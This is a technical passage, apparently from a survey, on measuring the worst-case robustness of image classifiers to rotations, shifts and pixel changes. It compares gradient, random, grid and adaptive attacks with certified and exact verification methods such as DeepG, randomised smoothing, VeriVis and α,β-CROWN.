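A simple model, not taken from the papers cited, illustrates how the two kinds of search compare. As in the worst-of-$k$ formula, $p$ is the share of the perturbation set that fools the network on a given image. Let $b$ be the probability that one gradient ascent from a random starting point reaches a point that fools it.

Suppose a network misclassifies a picture rotated by between −23 and −17 degrees, and the loss rises towards this range from anywhere between −26 and −14 degrees. If the attacker may rotate the picture by up to 30 degrees either way, a random angle fools the network with probability $p = 6/60 = 0.1$, and gradient ascent from a random angle succeeds with probability $b = 12/60 = 0.2$. Two random draws do almost as well, succeeding with probability $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$.

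An ascent of $T$ steps costs at least as much as $T$ random draws, because every step runs the network and then computes a gradient. It is the better use of that cost only if

$$b > 1 - (1-p)^T$$

Ascent is therefore worthwhile only where $b$ is much larger than $p$. With 200 steps, $b$ must exceed 0.87 when $p = 0.01$, but 0.0002 is enough when $p$ is one in a million.

For a standard network under small pixel changes, $p$ is near 0 and $b$ is near 1 on most images. Mądry and colleagues' standard MNIST network classified 99.2% of unaltered images correctly, but only 6.4% after a single gradient step with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. Adversarial training lowers $b$ on some of the images that still have errors. On an image with $b = 0.001$, one run of PGD would almost always fail, but at least one of 1,000 restarts would succeed with probability 0.63. Such images would explain Mosbach's result.

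For rotations and shifts, the published accuracies give the averages of $p$ and $b$ over the test images. The average $p$ is the error rate under one random transformation, and the average $b$ is the error rate under the 200-step gradient attack.

| Network | Average $p$ | Average $b$ | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 39.07% | 37.31% | −1.76 |
| ImageNet, standard | 36.61% | 36.88% | +0.27 |
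| ImageNet, augmented | 31.40% | 33.95% | +2.55 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 9.08% | 14.08% | +5.00 |
| MNIST, pixel-trained | 11.98% | 18.77% | +6.79 |
| MNIST, standard | 5.77% | 20.16% | +14.39 |
| CIFAR-10, pixel-trained | 41.67% | 66.76% | +25.09 |

On the standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the gradient steps added essentially nothing to the random starting point.

Gradients did help on the standard MNIST network, where an ascent was 3.5 times as likely to succeed as a random draw, and on the pixel-trained CIFAR-10 network, where it found errors on a further 25% of the images. Even there, ten random draws found more errors than one ascent of 200 steps. Engstrom and colleagues do not explain why ascent works so much better on the pixel-trained CIFAR-10 network. Training against pixel changes may make the loss vary more smoothly as the image rotates, but the same training did not make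 ascent more effective on MNIST.

### Whether a better gradient attack would have succeeded

These results come from one version of gradient ascent, with a single random start, a fixed step size and an ordinary training loss such as cross-entropy. This is common practice for pixel changes. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) calls PGD with cross-entropy the most popular white-box attack of its time. But settings that work for thousands of parameters may work badly for three, so the settings might be causing the failure. Engstrom and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they planned to try more powerful first-order attacks, but their 2019 study again used 200 steps of the same relative size.

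One sign that the attack's set-up was weak is that the augmented ImageNet network was slightly more accurate on the attacked images than on the unmodified ones. The random start raised accuracy, and the gradient steps lowered it again, but not quite to its original level.

Restarts would have made the attack much stronger. Every start is itself a random transformation, so an attack that counts its starting points does at least as well from ten starts as a worst-of-10 adversary that draws the same ten transformations. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, ten starts would have cut accuracy from 62.69% to roughly 20% or less, though mostly because of the random starts rather than the gradient steps. Ten runs would also take 2,000 gradient steps, while the grid cut accuracy to 2.80% with 775 queries. It is more efficient to draw many random transformations and run gradient ascent only from the most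 promising, as in the search that worked best for Lindner and colleagues.

The attack could also keep the most damaging point it visits instead of the last one. A run may pass through a point that fools the network and end on one that the network classifies correctly, because a fixed step size can overshoot a narrow peak and a higher loss does not always mean an error. Counting every visited point cannot raise the measured accuracy and may lower it. The reduction may be small, because a run that stops on a nearby peak visits only transformations close to its start.

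In *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, Barbany Mayor (2020) tested a search that keeps its best point but uses no gradients. It starts from the unaltered picture, draws a new transformation near the best one so far, and moves there if the new one is at least as damaging. It searches more widely after a success and more narrowly after a failure. On standard MNIST networks, this search did less damage than random or grid search. It left 37.61% accuracy after 10 evaluations and 37.87% after 100, while ten independent random draws left 27.19% and a grid left 0.00%. Barbany Mayor suggests that draws centred on the current point rarely reach the extreme transformations, where errors are most common. That is a different problem from getting stuck on low peaks, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about gradient ascent.

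A margin loss might help where the cross-entropy surface is flat. When only two classes matter, the cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin between raw scores. Its slope with respect to the margin has size $1/(1+e^m)$, which is about 0.00005 when $m = 10$. So when the network classifies a picture very confidently, cross-entropy is almost flat even if the margin is changing steadily. This could explain some of the flat regions on MNIST, but Engstrom and colleagues plotted only cross-entropy, so we can't tell from their plots. A margin loss would help less with separate peaks, since the margin also has to rise and fall between one fooling range and the next.

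The steps are also small, fixed at 1% of the parameter range. Larger early steps could carry the search across a dip, and smaller later steps could settle it on a peak. Each of these changes makes the attack stronger, but an attack that relies on many starts and long jumps is turning into a global search that uses gradients only for the final adjustment.

### A weak attack that chooses good training examples

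Yang and colleagues confirmed that gradient ascent is a weak attack using rotations and shifts, but found it a good way to choose training examples. They allowed the same rotations and shifts as Engstrom and colleagues and used the same 775-point grid. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and SVHN (photographed house numbers).

One of their CIFAR-10 networks correctly classified 89.70% of unaltered images. Its accuracy was 88.15% under the gradient attack but only 77.72% under the grid. Two other CIFAR-10 networks had accuracies of 89.87% and 88.84% under the gradient attack, and 69.74% and 64.26% under the grid, so the gradient attack ranked the first network last even though it was the most robust of the three. On one CIFAR-100 network, accuracy under the two attacks differed by almost 28 points. All the networks in this comparison were trained against gradient search,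 which probably makes the gradient attack look weaker than it would on other networks.

To choose a transformation of each training picture, Yang and colleagues either took five gradient steps from a random start or drew ten random transformations and kept the worst. Some networks trained on the transformed picture alone. Others also had a regulariser, which penalised them for giving different outputs on the original and transformed pictures. The table shows accuracy under grid search, averaged over five training runs.

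| Training | Worst of ten random draws | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no penalty | 71.17% | 69.74% |
| CIFAR-10, penalty on raw scores | 75.90% | 77.80% |
| CIFAR-10, penalty on probabilities | 77.34% | 78.89% |
| SVHN, no penalty | 90.35% | 87.29% |
| SVHN, penalty on raw scores | 92.04% | 92.32% |
| SVHN, penalty on probabilities | 92.27% | 92.62% |

Gradient search gave better results than random draws only when combined with a penalty, and on SVHN the advantage was very small. On CIFAR-10 it remained ahead even when the random method drew twenty transformations, which took about as much computing time. With the penalty on probabilities, gradient search gave 78.89% and twenty random draws gave 77.52%. Yang and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by measuring accuracy under grid search on the test set, so all the penalised figures are probably a little too high.

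A search can fail as an attack and still help in training. An attack has to find an error wherever one exists, because an image counts as robust if the search misses the transformations that fool the network. A training example can teach the network something without being the worst case or even fooling the network, particularly under a penalty that applies whenever the network's outputs for two versions of an image differ. That may be why gradient search needed the penalty to outperform the alternatives, although Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

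Training also repeats the search for each picture, whereas an evaluation has to succeed with one ascent. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues ran 80,000 training steps with 64 original pictures each, or about 100 passes over the 50,000 training pictures. Each pass starts the search from a new random transformation, so the network sees about 100 regions of each picture's perturbation set during training. Mądry and colleagues cite the same repetition as their reason for not using restarts when they train against pixel changes.

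### ManiFool and its distance from the worst case

*Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) introduced ManiFool, a stronger gradient method for geometric transformations. It looks for the smallest transformation that changes the network's prediction, rather than for any error within fixed limits. The size of a transformation is the length of the path that the picture traces through the space of pixel values as it is gradually transformed, divided by the size of the picture.

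For a competing class $j$, ManiFool tries to lower the score difference $g = f_y - f_j$, where $y$ is the network's original answer. It starts from the unaltered picture, and at step $i$ it changes the transformation by

$$u^{(i)} = -\lambda_i \frac{J^{+}\nabla g}{\|J^{+}\nabla g\|} + \gamma\, u^{(i-1)}$$

The gradient $\nabla g$ shows how to change each pixel to lower the score difference, and $J^{+}$ converts this into a change of angle, shift or scale. ManiFool chooses the step size $\lambda_i$ that lowers $g$ the most. The last term is momentum, which carries over part of the previous step and can take the search past a small rise in $g$. The search stops as soon as the answer changes. ManiFool repeats the search for the most probable competing classes and returns the smallest transformation found.

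Kanbak and colleagues compared ManiFool on 1,000 MNIST images with Manitest, an earlier method that searches a grid of transformations and is guaranteed to find the smallest one on the grid that fools the classifier. For rotations with shifts, the fooling transformations had an average size of 1.40 with ManiFool and 1.33 with Manitest, a difference of about 5%. ManiFool took 3.6 seconds per image and Manitest took 23.9. The difference in size was 9% for shifts alone and 1% for rotations, shifts and scaling combined.

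This is the best evidence that a carefully designed gradient search can do well with three or four parameters, but it comes from only one small network on MNIST, where Engstrom and colleagues' simpler ascent also had some success. An average can also hide failures. ManiFool might have found transformations about 5% too large on every picture, or the smallest one on most pictures and one twice as large on the rest. In an evaluation with fixed limits, some of those larger transformations would exceed the limits, and the pictures would wrongly count as robust.

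Engstrom and colleagues wrote that, because the loss has so many peaks, it was unclear how close ManiFool came to exhaustive search. The comparison with Manitest resolves this doubt only for MNIST. Kanbak and colleagues did not run it on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, where the simpler ascent failed, because they considered Manitest too slow for larger networks.

They also trained a network on ManiFool's examples. One extra pass over CIFAR-10 with these examples raised the average size of the smallest fooling transformation from 1.13 to 1.78, while random transformations of similar size raised it to 1.55. They measured this with ManiFool itself, so part of the gain could come from the network becoming harder for ManiFool to search. But the network also made considerably fewer errors on random transformations, which need no gradients. Engstrom and colleagues judged this training less effective than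 their own worst-of-10 training and blamed the difficulty of following gradients over so many peaks. Yang and colleagues later found that, with a penalty, five gradient steps chose better training examples than ten random draws, which makes that explanation less convincing.

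## How exhaustive a grid search is

A search like the 775-point grid is exhaustive only over its own points, though researchers often treat it as exhaustive. The perturbation set also contains every angle and shift between those points, where the network may still fail. Grid search can therefore overstate worst-case accuracy, and by more when the points are farther apart or the margin can change faster between them.

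### The spacing of the 775-point grid

The grid's angles are 2 degrees (0.035 radians) apart, so a pixel moves 0.035 times its distance from the centre between one angle and the next. A corner pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture, about 22 pixels from the centre, moves about 0.8 pixels. In a picture 299 pixels wide, a common input size for ImageNet networks, a corner pixel moves about 7 pixels. The shifts are 1.5 pixels apart on CIFAR-10 and 12 pixels apart on ImageNet.

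Every allowed transformation is within half a step of a grid point in each parameter. On CIFAR-10, half a step is 1 degree of rotation and 0.75 pixels of horizontal or vertical translation, so a corner pixel can be up to 1.4 pixels from where the nearest grid point puts it. On a 299-pixel ImageNet picture, a corner pixel can be up to 12 pixels away.

A search with gaps of this size can miss errors. Shifman and Weiss found that the worst one-pixel shift changed open-CLIP's label on about 15% of ImageNet photographs. With a limit of 24 pixels there are 2,401 whole-pixel shifts, and the grid includes 25 of them. On CIFAR-10 it includes 9 of the 49 whole-pixel shifts. Its other 16 shifts move the picture by 1.5 pixels in at least one direction, so interpolation blurs the picture slightly.

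### A check with 7,500 points

Yang and colleagues tested whether a finer grid finds many more errors. Their grid had 7,500 points (10 values for each shift and 75 angles), and they used it to attack three kinds of network on each of three datasets. The table shows accuracy under the 775-point grid, then under the finer one.

| | No penalty, original and altered pictures | No penalty, altered pictures only | Penalty on raw scores |
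|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 88.83% → 88.02% | 89.75% → 89.29% | 92.17% → 91.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.14% → 65.69% | 70.35% → 68.28% | 75.89% → 74.58% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.93% → 33.62% | 38.21% → 36.04% | 49.30% → 47.95% |

A finer grid with nearly ten times as many queries lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points and did not change the order of the three networks on any dataset. Yang and colleagues therefore used the coarser grid for their other experiments.

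The finer grid may still have missed errors that the coarser one found. If the finer grid's values are evenly spaced, the two grids share only 12 points. The finer grid also leaves out the unaltered picture, because ten evenly spaced shifts from −3 to 3 skip zero. If a picture counted as an error whenever either grid found one, accuracy would be no higher than the lower figure in each cell, and perhaps slightly lower.

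All nine networks were trained on the worst of ten random transformations, and the penalised ones lost the least accuracy on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. A network whose margin varies more sharply between neighbouring transformations might lose more. This hardly matters for the standard CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy is already down to 2.80%. It could matter on ImageNet, which Yang and colleagues did not test. The standard network there kept 31.42% accuracy under a grid with shifts eight times as far apart in pixels.

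### When a grid search proves robustness

A grid search can prove that a network is right everywhere between the points if there is a known limit on how fast the margin changes. Write $\kappa$ for the parameters of a transformation and $m(\kappa)$ for the margin on the transformed picture. Suppose that the margin changes by at most $L$ per unit of parameter:

$$|m(\kappa) - m(\kappa')| \le L\,\|\kappa - \kappa'\|$$

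Mathematicians call $L$ a Lipschitz constant. Suppose also that no allowed $\kappa$ lies farther than $r$ from the nearest grid point $g$. Then

$$m(\kappa) \;\ge\; m(g) - L\,\|\kappa - g\| \;\ge\; \min_{g'} m(g') - L\,r$$

If the smallest margin on the grid exceeds $L\,r$, the margin is positive throughout the perturbation set, so the grid search is a certificate of robustness for that picture.

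Degrees and pixels are different units, so it is easier to give each parameter its own constant and add up the changes. For the 775-point grid on CIFAR-10, the condition becomes

$$\min_g m(g) \;>\; 1 \cdot L_\theta + 0.75\, L_u + 0.75\, L_v$$

Suppose the margin changes by at most 0.3 per degree and 0.4 per pixel of shift, which makes the right-hand side 0.9. A picture whose smallest grid margin is 1.2 is then provably safe. If the smallest margin is 0.5, the search has found no error, but one could still exist between the grid points. Halving the spacing would lower the requirement to 0.45 and raise the number of points to 4,941, some of which may have margins below 0.5.

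Finding $L$ is hard. Computing the smallest valid constant for a network is NP-hard. Slopes measured between grid points don't establish a valid constant, because the margin may be steeper somewhere between those points. Multiplying the layers' maximum amplification factors gives a valid constant, but usually one that is far too large. If the best provable limit is 30 per degree instead of 0.3, the grid angles must be 100 times closer together to give the same guarantee.

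Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, argue that no grid search can prove robustness over a continuous parameter. They imagine an attacker who tries a million angles between 0 and 90 degrees and finds no error at 30 or at 30.00009 degrees. The network could still fail between those two angles, but the inequality shows how steeply the margin would have to fall. If the margin is 0.1 at both angles, it must drop to zero within 0.000045 degrees of the nearer one, a slope of more than 2,200 per degree. A fine grid with large margins is therefore good evidence of robustness even when nobody can prove a value for $L$.

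### How the number of points grows

Halving a grid's spacing doubles the number of values for each parameter, so with $d$ parameters it multiplies the number of points by about $2^d$. This is manageable for rotations and shifts but much harder for general affine transformations, which have six parameters because they also allow scaling, stretching and shearing.

| Parameters | Two values each | Ten values each |
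|---|---|---|
| 3 (angle and two shifts) | 8 | 1,000 |
| 6 (affine transformations) | 64 | 1,000,000 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10 pixel values) | about $10^{925}$ | $10^{3072}$ |

A computer that classifies 10,000 pictures per second needs 17 minutes to run a grid of ten values per parameter on 10,000 test pictures with three parameters. With six parameters, it needs 12 days. With 3,072, it cannot try every combination of the pixels' two extreme values, so exact methods for pixel changes, such as the one Tjeng and colleagues used, work from the network's equations.

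### Enumerating every distinct picture

Computers store pictures as whole numbers on a fixed grid of pixels, so a continuous range of angles may produce only a finite number of different pictures. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) presents VeriVis, a tool that generates all of them. If the network is right on every one, it is right on the whole range, and showing this doesn't require a Lipschitz constant.

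VeriVis moves each pixel to its rotated position and rounds that position to the nearest whole-number coordinates. As the angle grows, the rounded position changes only when the pixel's circular path around the centre crosses a line halfway between two rows or two columns of pixels. VeriVis computes the angles of these crossings for every pixel and sorts them into one list. The picture stays the same between neighbouring angles on the list, so one test per interval is enough.

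Pei and colleagues write in their introduction that rotations of up to 2 degrees either way require at most 95,496 angles for a picture 299 pixels wide. Their results table gives that figure for 224 pixels and 225,552 for 299. The table is probably right, because its figures, including 8,370 angles for a width of 100 pixels, grow roughly with the cube of the width. The count should grow this way because the number of pixels grows with the square of the width and the distance each pixel travels grows with the width.

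Checking one picture over this 4-degree range took an average of 714.5 seconds for VGG-19, an ImageNet network. The 775-point grid has only three angles in the same range. Pei and colleagues tested six ImageNet networks and found that, depending on the network, an average of about 8,800 to 45,600 rotated versions of each picture changed the network's label, or 5% to 27% of the maximum number of distinct versions. Each average covers only ten pictures, so one or two fragile pictures could account for much of it.

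The computation needed rises quickly for the larger set of rotations and shifts that Engstrom and colleagues used in their attacks. Scaling up the table's figures gives about 200,000 versions of a CIFAR-10 picture for rotations of up to 30 degrees with whole-pixel shifts, few enough to check for a modest test set. A 224-pixel picture with shifts of up to 24 pixels would have about 3.4 billion versions, and at the 5.9 milliseconds per picture that VGG-19 needed, checking all the versions of one test picture would take almost eight months.

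Whether enumeration is feasible also depends on the interpolation method. With bilinear interpolation, colours change gradually as the picture turns, so there are far more distinct pictures than with nearest-pixel rotation, even after the software rounds the colours to whole numbers. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, consider enumeration infeasible in that case. A guarantee for nearest-pixel rotation does not carry over to bilinear rotation, because the network receives different pictures.

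Pei and colleagues also report that VeriVis found up to 64.8 times more violations than a gradient method. This comparison is for brightness changes rather than rotation, and it counts every brightness level that changes a picture's label, instead of counting each misclassified picture once. For the ImageNet networks, VeriVis found an average of between 22 and 43 such levels per picture. A gradient method that found one level for every picture would therefore report 22 to 43 times fewer violations but give the same measured accuracy. The ratio is thus a poor measure of how far the gradient method overstates robustness.

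Another headline figure is that VeriVis verified 31.7% of pictures on average. This average covers reflection and three kinds of filtering on one network, with only three or four altered versions per picture for each, and does not include rotation either.

### Searching more closely where the margin is small

A regular grid uses as many queries on transformations where the network is very confident as on those where it nearly fails. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents GeoRobust, a tool that instead divides the parameter space adaptively to look for the smallest margin. GeoRobust is based on DIRECT, an optimisation method from 1993.

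1. Scale the parameters so that the perturbation set becomes a cube, and compute the margin at its centre.
2. Divide the cube into thirds along each parameter, and compute the margin at the centre of each new box.
3. Select the boxes that could contain the smallest margin.
4. Divide those boxes in the same way, and repeat until the attack budget runs out.

Step 3 selects boxes without a known Lipschitz constant. If the margin changes by at most $K$ per unit, a box with margin $m$ at its centre and half-width $\sigma$ could contain a margin as low as $m - K\sigma$. DIRECT selects a box if some value of $K$ gives it the lowest such bound and leaves room for a real improvement. For example, suppose a small box has $m = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.05$, and a large one has $m = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$. The small box has the lower bound if $K$ is below 1.11, and the large box does if $K$ is above 1.11,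 so the method can divide both. GeoRobust may also select additional boxes of the same size, since a graphics processor can classify many images at once.

The method always divides at least one of the largest remaining boxes, so it eventually searches everywhere. Wang and colleagues prove that the method converges to the smallest margin if the network has a finite Lipschitz constant. But reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ with $n$ parameters can take on the order of $(K/\varepsilon)^n$ iterations. With three parameters, halving the error takes eight times as many iterations in the worst case, as with a regular grid.

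Wang and colleagues compared GeoRobust with grid and random search on a ResNet-50 that classified 74% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly. They allowed rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and scaling of up to 10%.

| Transformations | GeoRobust | Random search | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Shift | 57% | 59% | 59% |
| Scaling and shift | 57% | 60% | 57% |
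| Rotation, shift and scaling | 46% | 49% | 46% |

GeoRobust matched the grid search except on shifts, where its figure was 2 points lower. Random search did as well as the grid on single transformations but 3 points worse on combinations. GeoRobust took 2.4 to 4.5 seconds per image, depending on the number of parameters.

GeoRobust also reports a lower bound on the smallest margin, and Wang and colleagues count a picture as verified when this bound is positive. The bound is an unproven estimate. GeoRobust uses the steepest slope between the points it has queried in place of $L$, then subtracts the largest drop that this slope allows within the box around the best point found so far. The bound may be too high if an unqueried part of the set is steeper or if the smallest margin lies in another box. The search is proven to succeed eventually, but an evaluator cannot use that guarantee to determine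 whether a particular search has run long enough.

Even if these bounds hold, they may not show which of two networks is more robust. Wang and colleagues tested 18 ImageNet networks on all three transformations combined. One ResNet-50 had 54.0% accuracy under GeoRobust's attack and an estimated lower bound of 31.1%. A wider version had 49.4% and 40.0%. The two measures rank these networks in opposite order, and the ResNet-50's true worst-case accuracy could be higher or lower than the wider network's.

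### Certified accuracy for rotations

Two kinds of method provide certificates for rotations with bilinear interpolation. DeepG, a verifier from 2019, applies the covering bound to the picture rather than to the network. It divides the range of angles into short intervals and, within each one, encloses every pixel value between two straight lines that depend on the angle. It fits these lines to sampled angles, then moves them apart far enough to cover the angles in between. This step needs a Lipschitz constant only for the pixel values, which can be proved from the interpolation formula. A standard verifier then checks whether any picture within these bounds could fool the network. Semantify-NN, the method of Mohapatra and colleagues, instead writes the rotation as extra layers at the front of the network, so that existing verifiers for pixel changes can handle it.

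Randomised smoothing changes the classifier. Like the voting that Engstrom and colleagues used, the smoothed classifier returns the network's most common answer over many random rotations. If the answer wins by a large majority, a small extra rotation cannot overturn it. For angles drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the guaranteed radius is

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

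Here $p_A$ is a lower bound on the probability of the most common answer, $p_B$ is an upper bound on the probability of any other, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 30$ degrees, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is about 38 degrees.

This formula assumes that rotating a picture twice gives the same result as rotating it once by the total angle. Interpolation breaks that assumption, because each rotation blurs the picture a little. Fischer and colleagues bound the difference and make the classifier robust to it as well. Their certificates hold with 99% confidence. On ImageNet, covering all the angles in this step required too much computation, so they sampled ten. They acknowledge that some of their ImageNet certificates formally hold only against random attacks such as worst-of-10. Transformation-specific smoothing (TSS), published in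 2021, is another method of this kind.

Wang and colleagues collected certified accuracies from earlier papers and ran a fine grid search on the networks released with TSS.

| | MNIST, ±50° | CIFAR-10, ±10° | CIFAR-10, ±30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG, certified | at most 85.8% | 62.5% | 10.6% |
| Semantify-NN, certified | at most 92.48% | 49.37% | not reported |
| Fischer and colleagues, certified | 82% | 37% | 22% |
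| TSS, certified | 97.4% | 70.6% | 63.6% |
| Grid search | 98.2% | 74.8% | 66.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the grid accuracy is higher than the TSS certified accuracy by 4.2 points at 10 degrees and 2.8 at 30. If both figures are for the same classifier, then for each picture in this gap, either the grid missed an error or the proof was too loose. They may not be, because TSS certifies the smoothed classifier and Wang and colleagues may have searched the underlying network. The other certified figures may come from different networks, so subtracting them from the grid accuracy would mix differences between networks with weaknesses in the proofs.

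*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) provides cleaner evidence about loose proofs. Its verifier, Super-DeepG, computes bounds like DeepG's on a graphics processor, up to 526 times faster. It was tested on one MNIST network, using 100 pictures and rotations of up to 30 degrees. Super-DeepG certified 86% of the pictures when it divided the range into 6-degree intervals and 98% with 1-degree intervals. The network and the perturbation set did not change, so the extra 12 points came entirely from tighter bounds. The network also classified exactly 98% of the unaltered pictures correctly, which matches the higher certified figure, so its worst-case accuracy on these 100 pictures is exactly 98%.

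On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues certified 65% of 100 pictures as robust to rotations of up to 10 degrees, and the network's accuracy on unaltered pictures was 74%. They did not run a grid search, so worst-case accuracy could be anywhere between 65% and 74%. A verifier called FGV, which uses simpler bounds, certified only 23% of the same pictures, even with intervals of two millionths of a degree. At least 42% of the pictures were therefore robust even though FGV could not certify them, so its result alone might make the network seem fragile.

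These certificates cover rotation alone, while the grid attacks by Engstrom and colleagues combined rotation with shifts. Cohen and colleagues certified shifts separately on MNIST, in steps of 0.2 pixels. Covering shifts of up to 3 pixels together with rotations of up to 30 degrees, in steps of 0.2 pixels and 1 degree, would take 54,000 pieces per picture, compared with 60 for rotation alone.

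## Testing attacks on problems whose answer is known

On rotations, grid search found errors that gradient ascent had missed, which showed that gradient ascent was a weak attack there. Grid search cannot provide this check for pixel changes, but evaluators can still test attacks on problems whose answer is known. They can use a network small enough for a solver to find the true worst case, plant an error themselves, or choose a perturbation set small enough to search completely.

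With an answer key, an evaluator can calculate an attack's detection rate. Take the images that the network classifies correctly when unaltered but gets wrong somewhere in the perturbation set. The detection rate is the share of them on which the attack finds an error:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on unaltered images} - \text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy on unaltered images} - \text{worst-case accuracy}}$$

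On the standard CIFAR-10 network under rotations and shifts, the detection rate was at most 33% for gradient ascent and at most 81% for ten random draws.

### Exact answers on small networks

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) compared a gradient attack with the exact answer on an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units and 97% accuracy. For each of ten digit images, they looked for the smallest pixel changes that would make the network classify it as each of the nine other digits, which made 90 problems. They first ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients to minimise the size of the change plus a penalty for not yet reaching the target class. They then used an exact solver, Reluplex, to check repeatedly whether a smaller change would work, until they knew the minimum to within 0.001.

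Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 problems for the $\ell_\infty$ norm. On these, the attack's changes averaged 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the true minimum averaged 0.038. On an adversarially trained version of the network, Reluplex finished 81 problems, where the attack's changes averaged 0.211 and the true minimum averaged 0.193. For both networks, the exact answer improved on the attack by an average of 11.6%.

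In many cases the true minimum change was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack found. In the worst cases, gradient descent first moved away from the true minimum and then settled in a worse local minimum. Starting from a random nearby point did not help much, but taking a small step towards the true minimum did. An attacker cannot know which direction that is.

The attack was still accurate enough to compare the two networks. On the 35 problems that Reluplex finished for both, adversarial training raised the average distance found by the attack from 0.042 to 0.18 and the true average distance from 0.039 to 0.165. Both distances grew by a factor of a little over four.

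An error in distance becomes an error in measured accuracy when the limit $\varepsilon$ falls between the true smallest distance and the one the attack finds. If the smallest change that fools the model is 0.038, the attack finds one of 0.042 and the limit is 0.040, the evaluator wrongly counts the image as robust. The same error would not affect the count at a limit of 0.1, because both distances are below it.

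Tjeng and colleagues measured accuracy directly, by turning the search for an error into a mixed-integer program. Their method relies on the structure of the ReLU, the most common unit in these networks, which passes on a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Suppose a unit's input $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$. Its output $y$ can then be described with a switch $a$ that is either 0 or 1:

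$$y \ge z, \qquad y \ge 0, \qquad y \le z - l(1-a), \qquad y \le u\,a$$

If $a = 1$, these conditions force $y = z$, and if $a = 0$, they force $y = 0$. The program also includes the limits on the pixels and requires some wrong class to outscore the correct one. Any solution is an adversarial example, and a proof that no solution exists is a certificate.

Many units need no switch because their input stays positive or stays negative throughout the perturbation set. The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues tested, a CIFAR-10 ResNet with 107,496 units, needed about 1,900 switches per image on average, and the solver hit its 20-minute limit on 0.31% of images. It hit the limit on 16% of images for an MNIST network with 500 units, trained by a different method, so the number of units is a poor guide to difficulty.

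For some of the MNIST networks, the solver reached a definite answer for every test image. The table shows error rates, along with detection rates calculated assuming that PGD also succeeds on every image the network already misclassified.

| Network | $\varepsilon$ | Error, unaltered | Error under PGD | True worst-case error | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 89% |
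| Fully connected | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 88% |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 82% |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 79% |
| Convolutional | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 57% |

The four convolutional networks have the same architecture, and each was trained for robustness at the $\varepsilon$ shown. PGD missed about one error in ten at the smallest $\varepsilon$ and more than four in ten at the largest. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the solver did not determine whether a few images had errors, so PGD's detection rate was between 77% and 82%.

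Tjeng and colleagues also found that PGD, run from a single random start, nearly always succeeded on images where a small change could fool the network. Its success rate fell sharply as the smallest change needed approached $\varepsilon$. When errors lie only near the edge of the perturbation set, fewer starting points lead to them. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a developer could exploit this by training a network to have as many errors as possible just inside the limit, which would make it look more robust to PGD than it is.

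### How far exact solvers reach in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has compared solvers every year since 2020. In the latest round, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the best tools combined fast bounds with case-splitting. They calculate a lower bound on the margin. If it is not positive, they split the problem into two cases, such as a particular ReLU being on or off, and repeat the calculation for each.

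The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 160 of 200 problems on two CIFAR-100 networks with up to 3.8 million parameters, with a limit of 100 seconds per problem. It settled all 18 problems on VGG-16, an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, but the allowed changes ranged from a single pixel to the whole picture. On two vision transformers with $\varepsilon = 1/255$, it settled 123 of 200. These transformers had two or three layers and under 80,000 parameters, so exact answers are still not available for the large models now in use.

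Exact methods now come close to a full answer for some networks at the usual CIFAR-10 limit. For one of the competition's benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. For a seven-layer convolutional network, it certified 35.49% of the images and ran out of time on 1.34%, so worst-case accuracy is between 35.49% and 36.83%. An attack that left this network with 40% accuracy would have missed errors on at least 3% of the test images. However, the network was trained to be easy to certify and classifies only 57.19% of unaltered images correctly.

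The competition also provides a recent check on gradient attacks. One entry, SuperSimple, uses only PGD to look for errors. Another, SobolBox, spreads sample points evenly over the perturbation set and refines the most promising ones, using only the network's outputs. The table compares the number of errors each found with the largest number any tool found.

| Problem | Inputs that can vary | Errors known | Found by PGD | Found by SobolBox |
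|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 47 | 38 | 42 |
| Sentence classification | 30 | 662 | 662 | 203 |
| Malware classification | about 4,000 | 29 | 29 | not entered |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | at least 33 | 33 | not entered |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | at least 39 | 35 | not entered |
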